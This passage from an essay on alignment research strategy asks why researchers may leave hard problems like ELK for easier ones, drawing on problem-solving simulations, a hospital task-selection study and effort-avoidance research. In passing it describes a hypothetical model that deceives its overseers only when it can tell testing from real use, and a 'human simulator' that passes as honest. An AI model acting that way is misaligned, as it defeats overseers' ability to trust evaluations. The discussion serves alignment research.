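where u is the velocity of the water at each point, Δu is the effect of viscosity, and B(u, u) is the effect of the flow carrying itself along. B moves energy around but doesn't create any. Tao replaced B with an averaged version that doesn't create any either, and proved that the flow in this altered equation can blow up. A proof that relied only on viscosity and the conservation of energy would apply to the altered equation too, where its conclusion is false. So no such proof can be right.

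Mathematicians call an example like this an obstruction. It rules out a whole family of approaches, including ones nobody has tried yet. The altered problem can do this only if it keeps everything those approaches rely on. If the aim is instead to teach people how to overcome a difficulty, the altered problem has to keep that difficulty.

The human simulator plays a similar role in ELK. It scores as well as the honest translator in the easy cases, so it rules out every method that relies on those scores alone. A serious proposal has to use some other difference between the two, such as how each arrives at its answers.

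Turning off difficulties one at a time can miss those that appear only in combination. Tao compares the method to a martial arts film in which a hundred villains attack the hero one by one, though they would win if they all attacked together. Suppose a model deceives its overseers only if it can both plan ahead and tell a test from real use. Researchers who study each ability in a model that lacks the other will see no deception.

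### Whether to do the hardest part first

Someone who has divided a problem still has to decide which part to start with. The usual argument for starting with the hardest part is that work on the rest is wasted if that part turns out to be impossible.

Suppose a project has two parts and both must succeed. The easy part takes 3 months and has a 0.9 chance of success. The hard part takes 6 months and has a 0.2 chance. The chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.18 in either order, but the expected time differs because the team stops if the part it does first fails:

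- Easy first: 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 months
- Hard first: 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.6 months

The team saves 1.8 months on average by starting with the hard part, because four times out of five it doesn't have to do the easy part.

However, this assumes that after six months the team knows whether the hard part has worked. Let d be the fraction of hopeless attempts that reveal themselves by then. If a hopeless attempt doesn't reveal itself, the team goes on to the easy part as though all were well. It now does the easy part with probability 1 − 0.8d, so the expected time becomes:

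- Hard first: 6 + 3 × (1 − 0.8d) = 9 − 2.4d months

The easy-first order still takes 8.4 months, because nothing comes after the hard part. The hard-first order is therefore quicker only if d is greater than 0.25.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt treats research as a stochastic decision process, a series of choices in which each action takes time and yields uncertain information. He used to do the easy parts first and often hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work useless. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

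In one version of this rule, failures turn up at a steady rate while people work. A part that takes time t and has a chance p of success then has a failure rate of ln(1/p)/t, and the part with the highest rate should be done first. The rates here are about 0.035 a month for the easy part and 0.27 for the hard part, so the hard part comes first. If only a fraction d of hopeless attempts are recognized as hopeless, the hard part's rate drops to ln(1/(1 − 0.8d))/6, and it still comes first only if d is above about 0.24. The threshold is nearly the same if failures turn up only at the end.

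Ill-structured problems tend to have a low d. They have no definite test for a solution, so a failed attempt can look just like one that needs more time. They also have no fixed set of steps, so there is always another variation to try. Steinhardt points out that when an experiment fails, the researcher has usually tried a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea. Before Tao's obstruction, mathematicians could take each failed proof about water as one person's mistake in an approach that might still work.

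So the argument for doing the hardest part first is weakest for the questions that critics think the field neglects. But even if d is zero, the team loses only 0.6 months by starting with the hard part, compared with a gain of 1.8 months if d is one. A team that treats every value of d as equally likely would still do better to start with the hard part, and should expect to take 7.8 months. These estimates leave out a worse outcome, which is that a team that mistakes a hopeless attempt for a success will finish the project and believe the result, whichever part it does first.

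The easy part may also teach the team something that helps with the hard one, and this can matter more than which part they do first. Suppose it raises the hard part's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. Over many such projects, teams that start with the easy part would average about 31 months of work per success, while teams that start with the hard part would average about 37, even if they could always tell when they had failed.

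Steinhardt also advises looking for a quick way to find out whether a part is feasible before trying to complete it. Suppose the team spends a month looking for an obstruction and finds one in a fraction r of hopeless attempts. If it then starts with the easy part, the expected time is 1 + 8.4 × (1 − 0.8r) months, which is less than 8.4 when r is above 15%. With ELK, the team would spend that month looking for a way the human simulator could pass the proposed training, much as Christiano and colleagues did in their game of proposals and counterexamples. It is much less clear what the team should look for when the question is what an aligned superintelligence would be.

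## What people do when a problem overwhelms them

The psychological explanation assumes that people who face ill-structured problems often move to manageable parts of them. Psychologists have studied this mostly by putting people in charge of simulated towns, companies and forests that are too complicated to master in the time available. There is also a large study of doctors at work and a very small exercise with alignment researchers.

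### The mayors of Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues thought that chess and similar puzzles were too simple and static to show how people handle political or economic problems, so in the 1970s they began to use computer simulations instead. *Komplexes Problemlösen* (Funke, 1986), a critical review of this research, describes their pilot study. Twelve students with an average IQ of 122 advised farmers and herders in Tanaland, a fictional African region, and had to improve living conditions there. The region started out in a stable balance, which nearly all the students destroyed, often with catastrophic results. They were committed to the task and took more and more measures as time went on, but many came to concentrate on only a few parts of it.

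The researchers then had 48 people each act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated small town with about 2,000 variables. According to Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, each mayor governed for eight two-hour sessions with the deliberately vague goal of making sure the town prospered. Mayors had to ask the experimenter for any information they wanted and then say what they wanted done, without being given a list of possible measures. Lohhausen is a fair example of an ill-structured problem because the mayors had neither a definite test for success nor a known set of steps.

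Dörner's 1983 lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity") compared the most successful mayors with the least successful. All learned at the start that many young people were out of work, transport links were poor and the swimming pool needed new tiles. The successful mayors worked out exactly what they wanted for the town, and their decisions stayed in similar areas from one session to the next. The unsuccessful ones behaved more like a repair service, dealing with whatever trouble was most noticeable and dropping it as soon as something else stood out more.

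Successful mayors also stayed with a topic for some time, went into the details and then came back to the main question. Unsuccessful ones wandered from topic to topic or got stuck in the details of one. Dörner calls getting stuck in this way encystment, which means treating a small aspect of a complex problem in great detail while neglecting its main aspects. The unsuccessful mayors made fewer decisions overall, and fewer in support of each aim.

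Wandering and encystment both leave the main problem unaddressed, although they look like opposites because one person can't stick to a topic and the other can't let go of one. Looking for retreat only among researchers with very narrow projects would miss those who start on a new big question every few months.

Across Dörner's simulations, people who did badly were significantly more prone to flight and aggression. Some got headaches, forgot appointments or overslept. Others preferred to discuss the purpose of the experiment with the experimenter, or passed their unsolvable problems on to another authority. Some responded aggressively and turned a simulated village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire.

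These contrasts are sharper than they would be across all the participants. Funke explains that the researchers ranked the mayors on a score combining objective results and subjective ratings, then compared the top 12 with the bottom 12, leaving out the middle half. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came before the failure. A mayor whose factory is losing money and whose citizens can't find homes has more emergencies to respond to, so failing may cause the wandering as well as result from it. Buchner similarly questions the finding that self-confident mayors did better, because the researchers measured self-confidence after the task, when people had a good idea of how they had done. With another questionnaire, Funke found a much weaker link to performance when people filled it in before the task.

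Sixteen hours as the mayor of an unfamiliar town is also very different from years of work in one's own field. Experience might protect people, but the evidence Buchner reviews is inconsistent. In one comparison, economics academics did better than students at running a small simulated company but not at helping a simulated tribe. In a repeat of the study, graduate students of business did better than other students at both. Higher stakes don't necessarily make people perform worse, either. In an experiment Buchner describes, two groups fought the same simulated epidemic, but one group believed it was smallpox and the other influenza. The smallpox group felt more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better, although neither group was in any real danger.

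In one respect, retreat was probably harder in Lohhausen than it is in research. The mayors couldn't swap the town for an easier one, and if they ignored a housing shortage, they saw it get worse. If an alignment researcher stops thinking about ELK, nothing in their daily work reminds them of it.

### Entrenchment and horizontal flight

In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) describe 24 errors they saw people make in three other simulations. The participants included 75 German and Austrian managers, who worked in groups on one or both of the longer simulations during training programmes.

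| Simulation | Task | Participants | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCO FINE | Raise the profit and market share of a chocolate company in Vienna | Managers | 1–2 hours |
| MORO | Improve the lives of about 500 semi-nomads, the Moros, at the edge of the Sahara | Managers, and 114 German and US students working alone | 1–2 hours |
| WINFIRE | Protect towns and forest from wildfires | 535 students from five countries, working alone | 15 minutes |

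Some groups had three hours to get through 24 simulated months of helping the Moros, and several spent half that time collecting information before they made their first decision. Dörner and Güss call this entrenchment, which means collecting information in far more detail than the task needs. It also happened in the chocolate company, where participants took elaborate notes from the tables and started calculating. To begin with, they only needed to know which parts of Vienna bought the most and least chocolate. A complete record of eight products in 23 districts has 184 entries, and they change every month.

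Dörner and Güss object that nobody can collect all the information about such a system, and that most of it would be irrelevant anyway. Their best objection is that some of it doesn't exist yet. The groups could learn how chocolate sales change with the seasons only by letting a few months go by, and they were putting that off.

However, Dörner and Güss don't compare the groups that waited with groups that started sooner, so we can't tell how much the delay harmed their results. They also describe a team that made the opposite mistake, drilling deep wells for the Moros and having the tsetse flies sprayed at once, without discussing goals or strategy. The cattle multiplied, ate all the grass and ruined the pasture for good, which makes ninety minutes of study look less foolish. Most alignment research is more like selling chocolate in this respect, because a bad experiment usually wastes some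 time and money and the researcher can then run another. Someone who reads for a year before trying anything may therefore be losing a lot of time for very little protection.

Dörner calls it "horizontal flight" when people escape into an area they can control but that isn't central to the problem. One team running a simulated chocolate company drew up a detailed production and sales strategy, with many medium-term and long-term goals, but couldn't adapt it to what happened next. Dörner and Güss considered this flight rather than ordinary business planning because the team did what it knew best and planned for a market it had largely imagined.

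In their other example, from the wildfires, one student announced, "I will deal with this one fire first," sent trucks and helicopters to it and cut down trees around it. Meanwhile, two other fires spread towards the towns, and one grew too big for the available crews to control.

This is the closest parallel to the complaint about alignment because the student was doing part of the assigned job. The work had some use in itself. It was a mistake only because of what was happening elsewhere on the screen, which someone looking at that one fire could not have seen. But some fires in the simulation go out by themselves. Before calling the same behaviour an error in a research field, we would need to know whether the neglected problem is growing, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

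People also gave up on useful work because they couldn't see it working. One team had been spraying tsetse flies, which endanger the Moros' cattle. When the count rose only from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year, the team decided that the spray was useless and stopped. The spray had been keeping the numbers down, and without it the flies multiplied, which was catastrophic for the herd. A researcher who leaves a hard question after a year without results may be making a similar mistake, or may be right to leave. The team could at least have found out by asking what would have happened to the flies without the spray.

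Dörner and Güss compare their approach to that of an ethnographer, who observes behaviour and lists it. They give one example of each error but did not measure how often it occurred or whether managers made it more often than students. They attribute most of the errors to people's wish to feel competent, a motive they infer from the behaviour itself. Only a handful of the 24 errors involve moving to something easier. The others include copying a competitor's product without checking that it suits one's own customers, and dropping a good proposal to avoid conflict.

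The study shows that intelligent adults, including managers, sometimes respond to an overwhelming problem by working on a manageable piece of it. But the psychological explanation works only if people do this often, which a list of examples can't show.

### Busy doctors and easy patients

Measuring how often people choose the easier task requires a record of many similar choices. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 90,000 patient visits over two years to the emergency department of a large hospital on the US East Coast. A nurse assessed each new patient, who then joined a shared computer queue from which doctors picked. The researchers counted the less urgent cases as easy. They could reconstruct who was waiting at any moment and how many patients each doctor already had.

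Each additional patient in a doctor's care raised by 18% the odds that the doctor would pick an easy patient next, a modest effect. A doctor who would normally pick an easy patient 20% of the time would do so about 23% of the time with one more patient to look after, and about 29% with three more.

In the short run, this helped the doctors get through their work. With an average load of 4.3 patients, the study's estimates imply that an easy patient took about 46% less time than a hard one. But that is little more than saying easy patients are quick to treat, and we can't tell from it whether the department as a whole was better off.

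To study longer-run effects, KC and colleagues split the doctors into halves by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger habit took 5.6% longer per patient, adjusted for patient difficulty. They also earned the hospital 0.291 fewer "relative value units" per patient, about 6% below the average of 5.15. These units measure the time, effort and skill that go into a case, and insurers use them to set payments.

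The researchers call this a long-term effect, but they compared different doctors rather than following the same doctors as their habits developed. Choosing easy patients may have deprived some doctors of practice, or doctors who were already slow may have struggled more with a heavy load and chosen easy patients sooner.

The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (*Management Science*, 2020) uses six years of data. Doctors who turned to easy patients when busy seemed to get more done in a shift, but the habit was associated with lower output once the researchers adjusted for case complexity. Easy cases were also associated with less improvement in doctors' speed than hard cases were. At least part of the apparent gain therefore came from counting all patients equally. Someone who judged a research field by its number of papers could make the same mistake.

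The laboratory part of this research, meant to explain this behavior, is much less reliable. In the 2017 version, 232 people copied out a text, half of them while also counting words in a song, and then chose between an easy and a difficult word task. In the busier group, 14% chose the difficult task, compared with 39% of the others. KC and colleagues concluded that the good feeling of completing a task explained the choice, and found no support for a sense of progress as an explanation. But the busier people reported feeling less good about what they had completed, and people who felt better tended to choose the difficult task. The published version instead explains the choice by fatigue and a sense of progress.

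Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four co-authors, was responsible for collecting and analysing the laboratory data. On the website Many Co-Authors, where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, the other three say they never had the raw data from that study, and none could confirm having what they would need to reproduce its results. Bradley Staats adds that Gino had no part in collecting, analysing or reviewing the hospital data. The findings about doctors therefore don't share this problem, but the laboratory study should carry very little weight.

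Unlike the simulations, the hospital study recorded professionals doing their real jobs, and it is large enough to detect small effects. However, it tested only the effect of a heavy load, such as a doctor having seven patients. A researcher stuck on ELK may also prefer something easier, but may have free time and not know how to use it. Picking quick cases can also be sensible in a busy department, because treating the shortest cases first keeps the average wait down.

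When a doctor passes over a difficult case, the patient stays in the queue and a colleague has to treat them, but nobody has to take up a research question. If researchers favored easier work even as modestly as the doctors did, a question might go unanswered for years because each month every researcher had something slightly easier to do.

### Convenient assumptions in a puzzle game

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raymond Arnold, 2024) describes an exercise with alignment researchers that uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally move around and try things out, but Arnold asks people to study a level, write a complete plan for solving it and give each step a probability, with the aim of solving the level on the first try.

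In separate sessions, three fairly junior alignment researchers each eventually reached a level of the game that looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each gave the assumption about a 70% chance of being true and carried out a plan that relied on it, which failed. Each then came up with another assumption they would not normally have believed, gave it 70% as well, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, although one of them lowered the estimate to 60% at some point.

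All nine predictions were wrong. If people's 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time, a run like this would happen about once in 38,000 attempts, so bad luck is a poor explanation even with only three people. Arnold's girlfriend got similar results from another group of bright young people, some of whom were 90% sure of plans that then failed.

A later group did better. It mixed younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of them rather pessimistic. One person produced a correct plan on the first try. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and had expected to be surprised but was still shaken by how unexpected the errors were. Because the groups differed in several ways, we can't tell whether experience, pessimism or luck explains the better results.

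This is closer to relaxing a constraint and forgetting to restore it than to retreat in the ordinary sense, since none of these people moved to an easier level. Alex Turner knew that his whiteboard assumption was unrealistic and later dropped it, but Arnold's participants talked themselves into believing theirs. Someone working on ELK might assume, because they see no other way forward, that an honest reporter will be easier to train than a human simulator. They could then work on the vault for years without feeling that they had left the hard problem.

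The participants' reasoning had some merit in the game, because the designer guarantees that every level has a solution. If a player can see only one possible route, that is some reason to think it works. The players' mistake was to treat the routes they had thought of as the only ones. Alignment problems come with no guarantee of a solution, so the fact that a plan needs an assumption is no evidence that the assumption is true.

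The game might also exaggerate the problem. Arnold points out that designers make puzzles more counterintuitive than most of reality. The exercise had no comparison group from another profession, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers are worse at this than anyone else. Arnold acknowledges that people learn their own field through years of trial and error. They may therefore judge its assumptions better than the rules of an unfamiliar game.

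Arnold noticed a related habit while practicing on puzzles. Some parts of a *Baba Is You* level are easy to push around, and moving them feels like progress, but they are often red herrings. Starting from the goal and working backwards was often quicker. On a problem from *Thinking Physics*, Arnold tried several approaches, built models and made estimates. This all felt productive and reasonable, but Arnold got the wrong answer, while a study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right.

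This is one person's recollection of a few puzzles, so it is weak evidence about how often researchers waste their time. But Arnold could discover the mistake because the problem had a known answer. Without one, a researcher working on future AI systems could keep feeling productive for much longer than an afternoon.

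## Whether avoidance is the reason

There are at least five reasons someone might drop an overwhelming problem for a manageable one. A researcher who puts ELK aside and takes up the grid may be protecting their pride, saving effort or escaping a bad mood. They may not have noticed that the two questions differ, or they may have reasonably judged that another month on ELK would be wasted. Protecting pride and escaping a bad mood both involve avoidance, because the researcher is getting away from discomfort. Saving effort involves avoidance only if the effort feels bad, and the other two explanations don't require any discomfort.

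### Protecting a feeling of competence

Dörner's own explanation of what he saw in his simulations is PSI theory, named after the Greek letter. Dörner and Güss picture a person's needs for affiliation, certainty and competence as three tanks. Approval fills the affiliation tank, and a correct prediction fills the certainty tank. Success of any kind fills the competence tank, while failures, surprises and disapproval all drain it. When someone struggles with a hard problem, the theory goes roughly like this:

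1. The person fails at something or meets something unexpected, and feels less able to cope.
2. Their body prepares for action, with tenser muscles and a faster heart.
3. Their thinking becomes coarser. They decide quickly and pay less attention to side effects and long-term consequences.
4. They look for something that will make them feel competent again. They may escape to an area they can control, notice only what fits their beliefs, or act just to be doing something.
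5. They feel better at once, and this relief matters more to them than the harm that follows later.

The success in the fourth step doesn't have to involve the original problem. Dörner and Güss suggest that even shouting at somebody and frightening them into silence can count. The theory's distinctive prediction is that a researcher should be more willing to return to ELK just after having a paper accepted on an unrelated subject, and less willing just after a rejection, while a pleasant weekend should not have the same effect as an acceptance.

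Nobody tested this in the simulations. Dörner and Güss linked 16 of their 24 errors to the need for competence only by inferring motives from behaviour, and they acknowledge that researchers can't test the theory until they find ways to measure the three needs. The theory is also very flexible. A drained competence tank is supposed to make people either hesitate or decide too fast. Unless the theory predicts which will happen, it can explain either one afterwards.

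*The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) illustrates the theory with one person thinking aloud while fighting the simulated wildfires. Güss and colleagues take one of this person's remarks, "Guess I'm not clear how to get trucks right to the fire," as a sign of the needs for certainty and competence. But they also use it to illustrate two older theories, as a sign of the need for achievement in one and the need for esteem in the other. The remark fits all three theories equally well, so it can't help us choose between them.

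### The cost of mental effort

People may also leave a hard problem because thinking hard is unpleasant, even if their pride is not at stake. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested whether people avoid mental effort when nothing else depends on it. They showed each of 43 people two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card had a coloured number, and the person had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from one card to the next, so people could keep doing the same task, while in the other it changed 90% of the time.

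People chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They had no reason to hurry, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. They weren't just avoiding mistakes either, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. People can also favour easier work without being aware of it. Twelve said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, even after the experimenters explained it, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

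Later studies found the same preference. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so higher intelligence doesn't seem to reduce avoidance. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 46 of 50 people mostly chose the easier one.

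These experiments measure people's choices, not their feelings. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks and then rated their effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire. Each extra point of effort that a task demanded came with an average of 0.85 more points of frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). This held for people with and without a university education, and for tasks with and without feedback. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clear. Average frustration across the tasks was moderate, though, at about 35 out of 100.

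David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and that people who enjoy chess enjoy it despite the effort. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the studies' question about effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people had started by choice. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* partly supports them. In that study, effort that a task required was associated with negative feelings, while effort that people chose to give was associated with positive ones. Someone who has chosen to work on ELK out of curiosity may therefore find the effort much less unpleasant than a volunteer sorting numbers.

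Effort aversion also leaves part of the complaint about alignment unexplained. It predicts that researchers will leave ELK for less tiring work, but many of the tractable projects also involve long days of difficult programming or mathematics. And in the card experiments nothing was at stake in the choice of deck, whereas a researcher who thinks ELK matters has a reason to put up with the effort.

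Psychologists also disagree about why effort feels unpleasant. Saving energy is too simple an explanation because, as Schoppek points out in *A dual processing approach to complex problem solving*, the brain uses about 20% of the energy in the blood almost regardless of what it is doing. The feeling may instead reflect what else we could be doing with the same attention. The discomfort would then be a rough judgement about how to spend our time, sometimes a good one, and we could not neatly separate avoidance from good sense.

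### Whether people run out of capacity

Perhaps people simplify hard problems because they can't hold a whole problem in mind. If this is the main reason, giving them something else to think about at the same time should make them do worse.

Schoppek tried this with 73 students, who used three sliders to control the doses of three drugs for a simulated patient. They had up to 15 rounds of about two minutes each to bring two substances in the blood to their target levels and keep them there. Half the students also had to listen to 25 sentences per round, such as "Oranges grow on trees", and say whether each made sense.

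The extra task made no significant difference. The median student needed 12 rounds without the sentences and 11.5 with them (p = 0.636). Both groups also learned similarly little about how the drugs worked, scoring 1.15 and 1.24 out of 5.

Schoppek takes this as support for Dörner's view that people try to save mental effort, because many students seem to have relied on trial and error even when they had nothing else to do. In 78% of rounds they kept adjusting two of the drugs that affect each other's results, and reached the targets in only 9% of those rounds. A more thoughtful strategy was to hold one drug steady and fine-tune with another. Students used it in 8% of rounds, and it worked 68% of the time.

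This counts against limited capacity as the main cause of failure in this task, but not very heavily. The sentences were verbal, while treating the patient meant watching graphs and moving sliders, so the two tasks may have used different parts of working memory. The time pressure also favoured intuition over analysis. With 73 students, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large. The sentences did change how much understanding the drugs helped. Among students who didn't have to listen to them, those who understood the drugs better succeeded sooner (a correlation of −0.51 between understanding and the number of rounds needed), but among those who did, understanding made no difference (0.02). ELK also has far more parts than the three-drug task, so capacity might matter much more there.

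Even if the students had capacity to spare, we don't know that discomfort kept them from using it. They may have thought their approach was working, or not cared much about an imaginary patient.

Another of Schoppek's findings fits poorly with PSI theory. In a second experiment with 77 students, the median science student needed 11.5 rounds to reach the targets and the median economics student needed 11, but the median arts or humanities student never reached them. Schoppek suggests that an arts student who struggles can decide that such tasks were never for them and give up, while a science student feels their self-esteem is at stake and keeps going. Nobody has tested this explanation, and science students may also have done better because they are more used to reading graphs. But if Schoppek is right, a threat to people's competence can keep them working on a problem instead of driving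 them away. Alignment researchers expect to be good at problems like ELK, so on this account they would resemble the science students.

### Relief from a bad mood

Procrastination research describes another version of avoidance. Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl explain procrastination as a way of repairing one's mood in the short term. People feel better when they put off a task that makes them anxious or bored, but they have to deal with it later.

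Steel, in *The Nature of Procrastination*, combined 691 correlations from earlier studies and found that people reliably procrastinate more on tasks they find unpleasant. They also procrastinate more when a task's rewards or penalties are far off, when they doubt their own ability, and when they are impulsive. ELK could easily be unpleasant to work on, offer only distant rewards, and make researchers doubt their ability. But someone who doubts their ability and sees no result coming may also have good reasons to work on something else. Steel also found only a weak connection between procrastination and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. We might expect a stronger connection if bad moods were the main cause.

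Two smaller studies help separate bad feelings from effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. As the task went on, their effort ratings tended to fall while their discomfort rose. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again. In *Bumpy ride ahead*, people who expected a difficult visual search reacted more negatively to a picture shown beforehand, but only if the picture was already unpleasant. Expecting hard work may therefore worsen an existing bad feeling without creating one. A researcher who dislikes being confused might dread working on ELK, while one who enjoys it might work just as hard and look forward to doing more.

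Some delays don't seem to require a bad mood. In *Construal Level and Procrastination*, McCrea, Liberman and colleagues gave German students a short questionnaire to return by email within three weeks for a small reward. Some students got questions that made them think concretely, such as how one would open a bank account, and others got questions that made them think abstractly, such as what sort of person opens one.

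| Experiment | Students | Returned early, concrete version | Returned early, abstract version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to do an activity, or what it implies about a person | 34 | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Examples of a category, or the category of an example | 50 | 19 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

In a third experiment, 51 students did the same art-rating task, but the cover sheet showed either a whole painting by Seurat or a close-up of its dots. Students who saw the whole painting were again less likely to reply on time, although the difference in how many hours the groups took was too small to be convincing. In all three experiments, the groups found the tasks about equally pleasant and difficult, so if abstract thinking delayed the students, it didn't do so by making the work feel worse.

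This would matter for alignment, because a question such as what an aligned superintelligence would be is extremely abstract, and researchers might put it off for that reason without disliking it. However, the theory behind the experiments is in serious doubt. It holds that people think more abstractly about distant things, and that abstract things seem further away. Researchers repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples for SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), and 19 failed to replicate. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a joint project by many laboratories, distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations on how abstractly people thought, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

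*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply by defenders of the theory, cites other recent large studies that did find the effect. Also, the joint project tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, while McCrea and colleagues tested whether abstract thinking makes people delay. Their result could hold up, but for now it depends on three small experiments, so it would be unwise to use it to explain anyone's career.

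The mood explanation predicts that the start date will matter. Putting a task off brings relief now, so a researcher avoiding ELK should find it easier to agree to work on it next spring than on Monday, and may well change their mind when spring comes.

### Answering an easier question without noticing

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a process they called attribute substitution. When people can't easily assess what they were asked about, they often assess something related that comes to mind more readily and give that as their answer without noticing the switch.

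Kahneman's best-known evidence comes from an earlier experiment with Amos Tversky. They wrote a sketch of an imaginary student, Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly but had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each, and another ranked them by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The average rankings had a correlation of 0.97. A third group estimated how many students each field had, which is relevant to likelihood, but those estimates had a correlation of −0.65 with the likelihood ranking. The people asked to judge likelihood had apparently judged similarity instead.

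A person may feel calm throughout this process, because an answer has come to mind and seems to answer the right question. The process fits the team that measures cheating on one test and concludes that its model has become more honest, but not a researcher who announces that they are giving up on ELK, since that researcher knows they are changing questions.

Judging Tom W. takes a minute or two, though, while a research project takes months and usually involves colleagues who can point out the mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often a substitution could go unnoticed for a year in research. It does suggest an easy check, which is to point out to the researcher that the grid is not the vault. Someone who had merely confused the two should be surprised and reconsider, while someone who was avoiding the vault may find another reason to stay with the grid.

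### Sensible reasons to stop

A researcher can also leave ELK because they have correctly judged that their time is better spent elsewhere. People seem able to recognise hopeless work. David and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how hard people's hearts worked as they did a mental task at one of four levels of difficulty. Effort rose with difficulty over the first three levels, but people stopped trying on the fourth, which was impossible.

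In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people move freely among several guessing games. One game was random, so practice could not help, but the others had rules that people could learn. People tended to avoid games they found easy, which is the opposite of what a simple wish to save effort would predict. The models that best explained their choices included learning progress, meaning how much a person's results had recently changed. Suppose someone's score rises from 50% to 70% on one game and stays at 50% on another. A person who follows learning progress will keep playing the first game, even if the second has the more interesting subject.

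This is a good rule if the scores are informative, because it keeps people from wasting their time on a random game. But ELK has no score, so a researcher following the rule would leave whether they were six months from a breakthrough or making no progress. A researcher can therefore leave an important, solvable problem without feeling discomfort or reasoning badly about their own experience.

People also simplify problems to save mental effort. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, argue that it takes effort to keep the details of a task in mind, and more effort to switch to a different way of thinking about it. In two online experiments with 377 and 294 adults, a model that included both kinds of effort accounted for when people planned well, when they planned badly, and how long they took. The same habit of saving effort led to both good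 and bad plans. So a researcher who keeps treating ELK as a problem about sensors, because they already know how to think about sensors, may be following a habit that usually serves them well.

Sensible reasons like these can still lead to a wrong decision, but a decision based on them should change when the evidence does. If somebody finds a clear first step on ELK, a researcher who left for lack of one should want to come back.

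### Telling avoidance from judgement

None of these psychologists tested working scientists choosing between research questions. Their experiments suggest that discomfort can influence such choices but don't show how often it does, and sound judgement explains several of the results just as well.

Giving researchers a hint about ELK and seeing who returns to it wouldn't show whether they had left to avoid discomfort or because they judged the problem unpromising. A hint would make the work more promising and more pleasant, so both groups should return. A better experiment would change who has to put up with the discomfort while leaving ELK's prospects the same.

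Suppose a researcher has spent six months on ELK and wants to drop it for a tractable project. A funder finds a colleague with similar skills who has also spent six months on ELK and is equally stuck. A coin toss decides whether the researcher makes a binding choice of the next three months' work for themselves or for the colleague. If the researcher thinks ELK is a waste of time, they should choose the tractable project in either case, because ELK would waste the colleague's time too. If they mainly want to get away from ELK, they should be more willing to choose it for the colleague than for themselves.

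The explanations would then come apart like this:

| Explanation | Do researchers choose ELK more often for the colleague? | What else should make them more willing to return? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting competence | Yes | A recent success at something unrelated |
| Saving effort | Yes | Learning that the other project is just as tiring |
| Relief from a bad mood | Yes | A start date several months away |
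| Unnoticed substitution | No | Someone explaining how the two questions differ |
| Sensible allocation | No | New evidence that progress is possible |

Researchers might choose differently for a colleague for other reasons. Three months without a publication could damage the researcher's own career, so the funder would have to guarantee both people's jobs and salaries for long enough that this hardly mattered. People may also take more risks with other people's time. To check for this, the funder could offer some researchers the same choice about a project that is just as unlikely to succeed but that they enjoy. If researchers choose ELK 20 percentage points more often for a colleague than for themselves, and the enjoyable project 12 points more often, only the remaining 8 points would suggest avoidance.

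One researcher's choice would prove very little, because we would never see what they would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If 30% of researchers chose ELK for themselves and 50% chose it for a colleague, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more for the comparison with the enjoyable project. There are probably not 186 people who have been stuck on ELK for six months, so the funder would have to include mathematicians, biologists and others stuck on other hard questions. The result would then be about scientists in general, because only a few of the participants would be alignment researchers.

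## From individual choices to the drift of a field

Even if discomfort drives some researchers away from ELK, that may not be why most of the field works on something else. A field can also drift because of who stays in it and who pays for it. Wentworth gives three causes for the drift in alignment and puts the one involving discomfort last.

### Selection, company interest and flinching

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth calls selection the "first and largest piece of the puzzle". He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and get a small grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some toy results. He feels he is making progress and funders can see he has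 produced something, so he carries on. Nobody can easily measure how much either project helps to prevent an AI takeover.

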